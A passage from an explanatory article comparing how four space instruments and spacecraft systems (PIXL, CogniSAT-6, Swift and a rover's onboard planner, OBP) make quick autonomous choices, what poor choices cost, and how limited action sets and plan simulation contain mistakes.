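Dynamic targeting has a similar problem with energy. Suppose a satellite has enough power for one more radar measurement and sees a moderately interesting cloud ahead. A greedy program measures it and has no power left when a much better storm comes into view a minute later. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) compares greedy methods with learned ones and with a planner that knows the whole path in advance. That planner is a useful benchmark, but a real satellite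 can't see that far ahead.

CogniSAT-6 avoided this difficulty by making one choice at a time in planned tests. Each test still occupied the satellite's only camera while it flew over roughly 600 kilometres of ground, so it could not photograph that ground normally. Operators who used dynamic targeting all day would have to weigh those lost images against the clearer ones gained.

PIXL's trade-off is easier to calculate. A hypothetical scan of 2,000 points at ten seconds each takes about five and a half hours. Giving 2% of the points an extra 20 seconds adds about 13 minutes. If a badly chosen rule selects half the points, the scan would take twice as long, which could displace other work or force the scan to end early. Capping the number of long measurements would limit the damage, but PIXL might then use them all before reaching the most interesting points.

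### How fast the choice is, and what a mistake costs

The systems that decide fastest do not have the most to lose:

| System | Time for the choice | Likely cost of a poor choice | Worse case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIXL | Seconds, before the beam moves on | A little measuring time | A scan that overruns |
| CogniSAT-6 | About 6 seconds of analysis within a 60 to 90-second turn | One cloudy image | A missed event that is over by the next pass |
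| Swift | Seconds to choose, a minute or two to turn | An interrupted observation | The lost start of an afterglow |
| OBP | Seconds per schedule, with many revisions a sol | A late or dropped activity | A lost drive, or a battery too low for the next sol's plan |

For CogniSAT-6 and Swift, speed is the main reason to let software choose. Nobody could review a picture and send a command within 90 seconds, so the alternative is to point the instrument without looking. PIXL could in principle wait for scientists to study the first scan, and sometimes a second scan would be worth it, but the arm would have to stay at the rock for at least another sol. OBP has more time than any of them, since some of its decisions affect activities hours away, but it needs to be on board because only software on the rover has up-to-date readings.

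OBP can affect nearly everything the rover does in a sol, and its team tested it for two years before it went into operation. The CogniSAT-6 team could fly a new cloud detector and fix its problems between tests, because a failure would lose only an image.

A short list of permitted actions limits the damage in all four systems, but it works less well for OBP. PIXL can only stay longer at a point, so its worst result is easy to work out. OBP's actions are just as simple individually, but it can combine them in a great many ways over a sol. A harmless delay in the morning can cancel an afternoon measurement, so the team simulates a plan before sending it as well as restricting each action.
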